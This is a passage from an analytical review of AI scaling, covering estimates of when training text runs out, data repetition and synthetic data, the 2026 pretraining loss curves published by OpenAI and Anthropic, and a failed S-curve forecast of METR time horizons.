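### The 2024 forecast by hand

The new forecast gave an 80 percent chance that models would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Most of it fits in one line. The largest datasets in early 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, and the stock will be about 400 trillion tokens when they catch up with it. The time this takes is

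t = ln(400/10) / ln(2.4) = 3.69 / 0.875 ≈ 4.2 years,

which leads to 2028. The compute-optimal rule gives a check, because a run of 5 × 10^28 operations, the size Epoch AI expected for 2028, would call for √(20 × 5 × 10^28 / 6), or about 4 × 10^14 tokens.

| Change in the assumptions | Years from early 2024 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 2028 |
| The stock is ten times larger | 6.8 | about 2031 |
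| The stock is ten times smaller | 1.6 | 2025 |
| Datasets grow 1.7-fold a year, as in the 2022 paper | 7.0 | 2031 |

A tenfold error in the estimated stock of text moves the date it runs out by only 2.6 years. The growth rate matters more, and so does the way developers use their compute. Many train a smaller model on more text than the rule suggests, which Epoch AI calls overtraining, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for customers. Using 100 times as many tokens per parameter at the same total compute takes √100 = 10 times as much text, which would have exhausted the stock in 2025. Fivefold overtraining moves the date about a year earlier. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was overtrained tenfold.

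Progress would continue for a while after the limit was reached, because developers could train larger models on the same text. This would shrink the part of the loss that depends on model size, A/N^α, but not the part that depends on the amount of data, B/D^β. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could yield as much improvement as another hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training before progress plateaus. Their estimate assumes that the two terms are independent. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this assumption fails when text is scarce, since the penalty for having too little text grew with model size.

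### Using the same text again

Repeating text is the cheapest way around the limit, and Muennighoff and colleagues measured how far it goes. They trained more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters. One of the largest, trained on 44 billion tokens four times over, ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. They summed up the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would do as much good:

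D' = U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15))

Here U is the amount of unique text and r is the number of repeats after the first pass. The benefit of repeating text shrinks as r grows.

| Passes through the text | Worth this many passes of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 15.4 |
| without limit | approaches 16 |

Under this formula, repeating a body of text can increase its effective size at most sixteenfold. In practice the limit is lower, because some models start to memorise the text and get worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in a run with 44 passes, but their formula does not account for it.

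*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared each training run that repeated text with two others, one that used the same text once and one that had fresh text throughout. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes in models with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models with 300. When the amount of unique text stayed the same, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The largest models tested were tiny by commercial standards, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but the trend suggests that very large models would benefit less from repeating a small amount of text.

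Some of this ceiling came from the training settings. Muennighoff and colleagues had kept weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero and discourages memorising, at a single low value. When Xu and colleagues tuned it to a higher value for a 257-million-parameter model with only 100 million tokens of text, the loss fell from 3.88 to 3.42. They then also trained their models on copies of the text with random words blanked out, which gave a further gain equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

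Developers can also get more text by training on web pages they had filtered out. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, using samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One widely used filter keeps only 1 or 2 percent of the archive. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered pages than on any of five filtered versions. The models even improved when the researchers added pages with their words in random order, presumably because related words still appeared together. But for the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers expect unfiltered text to do better only when training reaches around 10^30 operations, which is about 2,000 times the largest pretraining run so far and five times what Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

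Developers still filter training text at today's scale, but filtering too strictly can make models worse. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the top tier of text got worse past about 10^21 operations, once they had exhausted it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers repeated their best text and synthetic text several times and left out the large medium-quality pools.

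### Text written by models

Language models could in principle supply any amount of text. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024. That is 36.5 trillion a year, about four times the stock of good text estimated in the 2022 forecast.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models degrade when each one trains only on the output of the one before, an effect called model collapse. They started from Wikipedia articles, and by the ninth generation a passage about medieval church building had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Rare facts disappear first because they are more likely to be left out of a sample. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a fact, a random sample of a thousand sentences has a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) of missing it, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot pass the fact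 on. Real samples are much larger, but they can still miss facts that are rare enough.

The experiment is a poor model of what laboratories do, since they can keep the human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that if each generation adds synthetic text to the original text, the loss levels off instead of climbing. The rare sentence in the example above would stay in the training set. Collapse is a more serious worry when developers collect text from the web without knowing who wrote it. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites an August 2026 count by Pew, which found signs of AI writing in over a third of the pages put online since ChatGPT came out. The web is therefore adding human text more slowly than its growth suggests.

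Synthetic text works best when something outside the model can check it. AlphaZero could learn from games against itself because the rules decide who won. Proofs and programs can be checked too. Ordinary prose has no comparable test, and developers mostly have a model rewrite human documents as summaries, questions and answers, or textbook passages. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) stresses that the rewritten text has to stay close to its source. Rewriting can make a fact easier to learn, but it can't supply facts that neither the source nor the rewriting model contains.

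In 2024, people doubted that anyone could produce enough synthetic text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion synthetic tokens and feed them back in (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft's Phi models had shown that synthetic textbooks make small models unusually good, but Interconnects' *We aren't running out of training data* found no indication of how many such tokens Microsoft could reliably make. At the end of that year, Phi-4 used about 400 billion. By February 2026, the developers of Trinity Large, an open model, had generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its pretraining, which used 17 trillion tokens in all (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*). The volume problem looks solved, but it is still unclear how much fresh human text those synthetic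 tokens replace.

### Experts, books and private messages

Companies can't hire enough people to write the text they need for pretraining. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Laboratories instead buy small amounts of expert work. In October 2025 Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and engineers to write problems and grade answers for AI companies, said it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. If they earned $50 and wrote 1,000 words an hour, that spending would produce 11 billion words a year, less than a thousandth of Llama 3's training set. A few thousand good problems can help a great deal in the later stages of training, but expert data can't replace the web in pretraining.

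Books are a larger reserve. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese trade-press article from July 2026, describes AI companies buying old books in orders of 1,000 to a million, and booksellers' sales rising fivefold within months. A million books of 100,000 words each contain about 125 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of Llama 3's training data. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books. Scanning all of them would give about 16 trillion tokens at that length, enough for roughly one more dataset the size of Llama 3's.

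Copyright law limits how much of this text a company may use. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the "fair use" exception to US copyright allowed Anthropic to train on books it had bought and scanned. The ruling did not cover the pirated copies in Anthropic's library, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge of the same court, decided a similar case in Meta's favour but wrote that training on protected books without permission would often be illegal, because machine-written books could ruin the market for the originals. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) observes that access to the web is also becoming more conditional.

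The largest unused source of text is private data. Epoch AI estimates that social platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens. Using all of this data would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half. It would also gravely violate privacy, and the data is divided among rival companies.

### Peak data

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, told the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver that pretraining as people knew it would end. "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more," he said. He called data the fossil fuel of AI, since there is only one internet, and suggested that agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers might come next.

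The comparison with oil is partly right, because there is only one internet and it grows far more slowly than training runs do. But training doesn't use text up, and the usable share of it has risen each time someone found a better way to sort or reuse it. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 is also some evidence against a peak in 2024.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of better sorting. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public collection of text. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had voted up. The latest, UltraFineWeb, drew on scrapes of the whole web and used a trained classifier to pick out pages likely to improve a model. Patel and Han trained models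 with old recipes on new text and with new recipes on old text, using up to 10^19 operations per model.

They could not compare the models by loss, because the models had learned from different text. Instead they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, and they repeated runs to average out some of the noise. Better data cut the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut compute about 44-fold. Over six years, that is an efficiency gain of roughly 50 percent a year from data and 25 percent a year from models.

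Patel and Han give good reasons not to conclude from this that model research hardly mattered. Much of that research made very large training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, problems that don't arise in a run of 10^19 operations. GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute. Small models also have little capacity, so the quality of their training text matters more than it does for large models, which may do better on more text of lower quality, as Mohri and colleagues found. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic text. If it turns out to add little, they write, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, because curating a fixed body of text can only help so much. They have no particular reason to expect that, and they note that AI systems could soon speed up the trial and error involved in choosing data.

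I find the size of the data gain less surprising than it first looks.

 The forecasts counted tokens as if they were all alike, while developers were learning to pick the ones that taught a model most.

### How much of the stock is in use in late 2026

The leading companies don't publish how much text they train on, but open models use a small part of the stock. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, nearly half of them possibly synthetic, equal to about 6 percent of the 300 trillion Epoch AI estimates are available. The German-English model's first training phase used about 23 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 8 percent. If datasets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from early 2024, the largest would now have about 110 trillion tokens.

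The compute used in the largest runs gives a rough estimate of the rest. The estimate depends heavily on the number of tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at 20 and Mohri and colleagues, following DeepSeek's V4 model, put at 600.

| Training run | Text needed at 20 tokens per parameter | Text needed at 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 operations (about Grok 4) | 41 trillion tokens | 220 trillion |
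| 1.2 × 10^28 operations (nine months of Colossus 2) | 200 trillion tokens | 1,100 trillion |

These are upper estimates because part of the compute goes to reinforcement learning. Even so, a run of Grok 4's size could use between a seventh and three-quarters of the stock of text, and the largest data centre now running could exhaust it. The 2024 forecast may still be right about when text will run out, even if synthetic text and better training make that date matter less.

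Most languages have already run short of training text. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese accounts for 1.3 percent of web content, compared with nearly half for English. Much of what people write in Chinese is inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners don't share it with other developers, so the shortage of Chinese text is largely a lack of access. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028.

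In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), models kept improving well beyond four passes through a small, carefully chosen collection of German text, and the larger of two models gained more from the extra passes.

Smaller languages have much less text to repeat. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, one large public collection holds on the order of 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian after filtering, enough for a compute-optimal model of about 7 million parameters. They more than halved the loss on that amount of text by using far larger models and many more passes. This took about 7,000 times the compute, which is feasible at this scale. But if repetition can stretch text at most sixteenfold, 100 million tokens are equivalent to at most 1.6 billion tokens of new text, a ten-thousandth of what Llama 3 had. Anything beyond that has to come from new writing or from what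 a model has learned in other languages.

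## Pretraining: reports of a plateau, 2022 to 2026

While Epoch AI was estimating how much text remained, others doubted that training on more of it would help for much longer. The best known was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, who made the case in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (*Nautilus*, March 2022). People still argue about whether he was right, partly because the title overstates the essay's argument.

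### What Marcus claimed

Marcus's essay criticized the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues had published two years earlier. He regarded them as observations that might not hold forever, like Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip production that had arguably begun to slow. He also objected that the laws measured how well a model predicts words, and a model that predicts words better does not necessarily understand more. When Marcus and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, it continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die.

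He wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", citing research on models larger than GPT-3 in which scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with symbolic AI. A purely symbolic program had just beaten the best neural networks three to one in a contest at the dungeon game NetHack.

Returns had not yet diminished much in March 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and it scored 298 out of 400 on the American bar exam, compared with 213 for GPT-3.5. It also improved on almost everything else.

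Marcus has defended the essay mainly as an argument about general intelligence. He told *Communications of the ACM* that it was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), he went through the essay point by point, marked most points as still true and said he would slightly soften the title. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (early 2025), he wrote that industry leaders such as Satya Nadella of Microsoft now accepted his view that scaling laws were not laws of physics. He acknowledged one more huge advance since the essay, and said he had not foreseen how well OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports, might work.

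That claim is hard to test, because nobody has tried scaling alone for long enough. Developers added something to pretraining, as Marcus expected, but they mainly added more learning, and hand-written rules played a small part. Marcus counts the fixed rules that check some of a model's answers during training as a symbolic technique. That is partly fair, but the rules only grade the answers, and the network still has to learn how to find them.

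### November 2024 and GPT-4.5

In November 2024 the press began to report the diminishing returns that Marcus had described. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of expectations. Sam Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall".

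These reports could have meant that the new models' loss was falling more slowly than the scaling laws predicted, or that it was falling as predicted but users did not benefit much. Most of the coverage did not distinguish between the two, and outsiders had no figures to check.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Lockwood reports in *GPT 4.5* that the team that trained it treated each whole GPT number as a hundredfold increase in compute, so half a number meant roughly tenfold. GPT-4.5 solved 36.7 percent of the problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for school students, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model. But o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason step by step, solved 87.3 percent. Developers paid 30 times as much for each token they sent to GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service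 within five months.

### OpenAI's record of loss

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published figures that outsiders had lacked, the loss of OpenAI's base models (models that have been pretrained but not trained further). He wanted developers to adopt shared limits on loss, and accepted that the figures would help competitors.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that, after "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05. It then gives "like" 0.2 and "chocolate" 0.02. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithms:

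(3.00 + 1.61 + 3.91) / 3 = 2.84

A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 would have a loss of 2.61.

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it knew was not on the web and so could not have been in the training data. According to Lockwood's notes, the GPT-4.5 team was already calling this code its best test, so it was not chosen for the occasion. Code is far easier to predict than conversation. GPT-4o's loss was about 0.903, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 41 percent.

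The record covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to it, leaving out a newer internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At these rates, loss fell by 0.117 in the nine months from February to November 2026, more than the 0.07 of the previous three and a quarter years.

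Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, despite coming almost three years apart. Raschka takes the record as confirmation that pretraining had not plateaued. That is right about 2026 and about what was possible earlier, but "plateau" reasonably describes most of the models OpenAI sold between 2023 and the end of 2025.

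GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss of about 0.876, so a bigger model did predict slightly better. Under the 2020 power law, ten times the compute should cut loss by 11 percent, from 0.90 to about 0.80, but GPT-4.5's loss was only 3 percent below GPT-4o's. The comparison is rough because the law came from web text, GPT-4o used newer methods than GPT-4, and the calculation leaves out E, the part of the loss that no model can remove. Still, it suggests that the reporters of November 2024 had heard about a real disappointment.

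After this disappointment, pretraining plateaued because of price. OpenAI had a base model with a lower loss, but it was too expensive to run for most uses, and a cheaper way to improve its models had just appeared.

### Reasoning models

The cheaper way was to apply reinforcement learning to problems with answers that a computer can check. The model writes many attempts at a problem, each a long series of steps. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. A reasoning model trained this way learns to try an approach, find an error and start again, although nobody has shown it how.

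In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave the clearest demonstration that a model could improve without a lower pretraining loss. It trained its existing base model, V3, with reinforcement learning alone, and the share of AIME math competition problems the model solved rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

Reasoning models can also give better answers when they use more computation. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, solved 74 percent of AIME problems with one attempt each, and 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts.

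Comparing models over several years is difficult because old tests become too easy and few models have taken all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. It uses a method from school examinations, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit higher has a 73 percent chance. Epoch AI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

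Pachocki's figures can be compared with such scores. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a comparison by Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, who used Anthropic's own version of the index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.903 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.903 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.903 | 149 |
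| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A larger pretraining run gave GPT-4.5 a ten-point gain over GPT-4o. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a minimum for a model's capability but no maximum. Marcus complained in 2022 that predicting words was the wrong thing to measure, and he and Kaplan now agree on this narrower point.

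The effect is visible across the industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, fitting each curve to earlier results only and checking how well it predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best fit was usually two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

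The fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent training at that kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, too few to rule out a change. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Progress in other work, such as writing legal arguments, may have sped up much less.

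Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may also be impossible to repeat. If a company uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning, it can multiply the latter by 100 and only roughly double its total compute. Another hundredfold increase would raise the total from 200 units to 10,100. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on LessWrong, makes this argument about the length of tasks that models can complete, and concludes that if the acceleration stopped soon, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

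### Three explanations for the break in 2026

Pretraining began to produce gains again just as it seemed to have reached its limit, and people disagree about why. The size of the change is also uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times the earlier rate, depending on the method used to fit the trend.

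The change might not be real. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. A small sample makes any single score less reliable, but it matters less for comparisons between models, because every model had to predict the same code and an unusually easy sample would lower all the losses.

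Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, are another possible source of error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer in 2024 with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph does not correct for this. If the new tokenizer covered the same code with 10 percent fewer tokens, an equally good model would look worse, with a loss of 1.00 per token instead of 0.90. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and exaggerated the plateau. It could not explain a steep fall that began almost two years later, unless OpenAI has changed tokenizers again.

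A change in the mix of training text is harder to rule out as an explanation for better scores. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from working out how much code to include. OpenAI tests on code, so a model trained on a larger share of it would score better even if it were no better at predicting other text.

AI systems may also have begun to speed up AI research. The main evidence concerns Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises an assessment by METR, which found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. The assessors thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted.

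Outsiders cannot check the assessors' reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how much help researchers would need for progress to double. A model's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. If the two used to contribute equally to growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If compute contributed less, the figure is closer to two. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need compute. If both matter equally and experiments do not speed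 up, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about twelve times.

By the same arithmetic, AI assistance alone is unlikely to explain OpenAI's break. Under the power law, loss falling seven times as fast means that effective compute is growing about seven times as fast. Better methods alone could achieve that only if researchers' output rose at least 49-fold. A fourfold change, the bottom of METR's range, would require a rise of at least 16-fold, which is less implausible. But OpenAI must have developed the first models on the steeper line largely in 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. Lorica also reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, which would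 mean that most of the effect is still ahead.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, offers a less exciting account. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, during which its researchers kept having ideas and the company kept buying chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a new base model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It appeared around March 2026, close to the break in METR's graph. After Spud, OpenAI could use its spare compute for several larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which leaves enough time if a large run takes three to four months. He does not insist that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the explanation to beat.

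Compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. By a rough estimate from the old scaling law, that growth would reduce a loss of 0.90 by about 0.07 in a year.

| | Fall in loss per year |
|---|---|
| Scaling law of 2020, with compute growing fivefold a year | about 0.07 |
| OpenAI, late 2022 to February 2026 | 0.022 |
| OpenAI, since February 2026 | 0.156 |
| OpenAI, average over the four years | about 0.05 |

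OpenAI's loss fell far more slowly than the law predicts for three years, then far faster, and the average over the whole period is unremarkable. A backlog would produce roughly this pattern. The check leaves out improvements in methods, which should have made loss fall faster than the law predicts, and it assumes that OpenAI's pretraining runs could have kept pace with the industry's. If gw is right, the line should become less steep once OpenAI has used up its old ideas and spare chips, whereas steadily improving AI researchers would keep it steep or make it steeper.

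### Anthropic's curve and the missing break

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. The curve runs from Claude 1 to a system that Anthropic uses only internally. Each company tests on its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, not their heights.

According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's account quite well, since a company without a backlog should show a smaller change in trend. The speedup that both companies share needs another cause, perhaps AI assistance or better training data.

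More compute seems a weak explanation for Anthropic's progress. According to Faisal, co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 operations each, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Some of these models were among the best in the world when they came out.

It is also disputed whether Anthropic's doubling of speed needs a new explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, compares the ECI scores of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Each company has had a single doubling, so Anthropic's may be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. Commentators credit coding agents with Anthropic's doubling, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way in 2024,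 when agents were not good enough.

Strangely, OpenAI's capability scores show no matching break. A model that predicts text much better ought to do better on tests, yet neither the ECI nor METR's own index changed pace around February 2026. Techkoll describes a tentative explanation that three METR researchers published on December 5. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text they write while working on an answer. Both indexes let models write a great deal, so a model can raise its score by using those tokens better even when its base model has barely improved. Over time, OpenAI's models have differed in how much they gained from better base models and how much from better use of output tokens.

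On this account, the indexes kept rising steadily through 2024 and 2025 because models were learning to use long answers, and in 2026 more of the gain came from a better base model. If so, the break should appear on tests that strictly limit how much a model may write.

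## A plateau forecast from a fitted curve, February 2026

In February 2026, about when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania published a paper suggesting that another measure of AI progress might soon level off. They had fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons, which put the inflection point eight months earlier.

### What METR measures

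A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because models were reaching top marks on ordinary tests within a year or two, while task length has no maximum. They collected 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes seconds, to work that takes many hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and used the average time of those who succeeded as the task's length. Each model then tried each task about eight times.

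For each model they fitted

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

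GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the models in between lie close to a straight line, which means exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95 percent interval from 166 to 240. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They also considered an S-curve, but thought that without any sign of levelling off it was "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

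### The S-curve fit

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, tried it anyway. They took the 15 models that had led the field between GPT-2 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and fitted

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where d is the model's release date, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and γ is the ceiling. The other two constants set the speed and the timing. The best fit put the inflection point at June 6, 2025.

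They also fitted a model with two parts, h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r). The base model's ability is b, and r is the ability that reasoning training adds, which counts only for reasoning models. In the main version, b and r each follow an S-curve, with estimated inflection points at November 21, 2024 for b and June 6, 2026 for r. On this account, base models improved until scaling them became too expensive, reasoning training then kept progress going, and the gains from reasoning would eventually flatten too.

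The table gives the error of each fit. Horizons are in minutes, so the square root of the mean squared error is roughly the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, each an S-curve | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, each a flexible curve | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
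| Two parts, each an exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They made stronger claims in the abstract, where they wrote that the data do not support exponential growth even in the shorter term, and in the conclusion, where they described progress as plateauing or possibly linear. Readers therefore had some reason to treat the paper as a forecast.

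### What the fit implied, and what happened

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the fit implied that horizons could at most double from their June 2025 level. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates from around that date as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 (lower than the figure in the original paper) and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. These estimates put the midpoint at about 1 hour 45 minutes and the ceiling at about three and a half hours.

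Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling. METR added it to its list on December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the date on the S-curve paper, with a horizon of nearly five hours. The paper's data stop at a model released five days before Opus 4.5. On February 20, eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now puts at about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a week of work, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

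| Model | Single S-curve | Doubling every 207 days from GPT-5 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | under 3.5 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | under 3.5 hours | 4.2 hours | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | under 3.5 hours | 11 hours | about 40 hours |

The estimates are rough, and the rows are not strictly comparable because METR enlarged its set of tasks in early 2026. METR (2026) describes its intervals as very wide, often a factor of two in each direction. The estimate for Opus 4.6 depends more than most on how METR fits the curve, because few tasks are long enough to test that model. Other reasonable curves lower its horizon by up to 35 percent, and leaving out the public tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Either change still leaves it well above three and a half hours.

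The original exponential was also too low, by a factor of nearly three in February and between three and four in November. Growth had sped up when developers began training reasoning models, and a line fitted to six years of data was slow to reflect it. Kwa and colleagues had noticed the possible speedup and written that, if it lasted, a model with a one-month horizon might arrive as early as 2027.

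The two-part model did somewhat better than the single S-curve because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, but it also had a ceiling. If the exponential was right up to June 2026, horizons were about six hours that month. The reasoning part could at most double them, and a little more growth in the base part would put the ceiling at perhaps 12 to 15 hours.

### Why the early data could not fix the ceiling

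Early on, a logistic curve with ceiling c and inflection point t0 is close to the exponential

h ≈ c · e^(−k·t0) · e^(kt)

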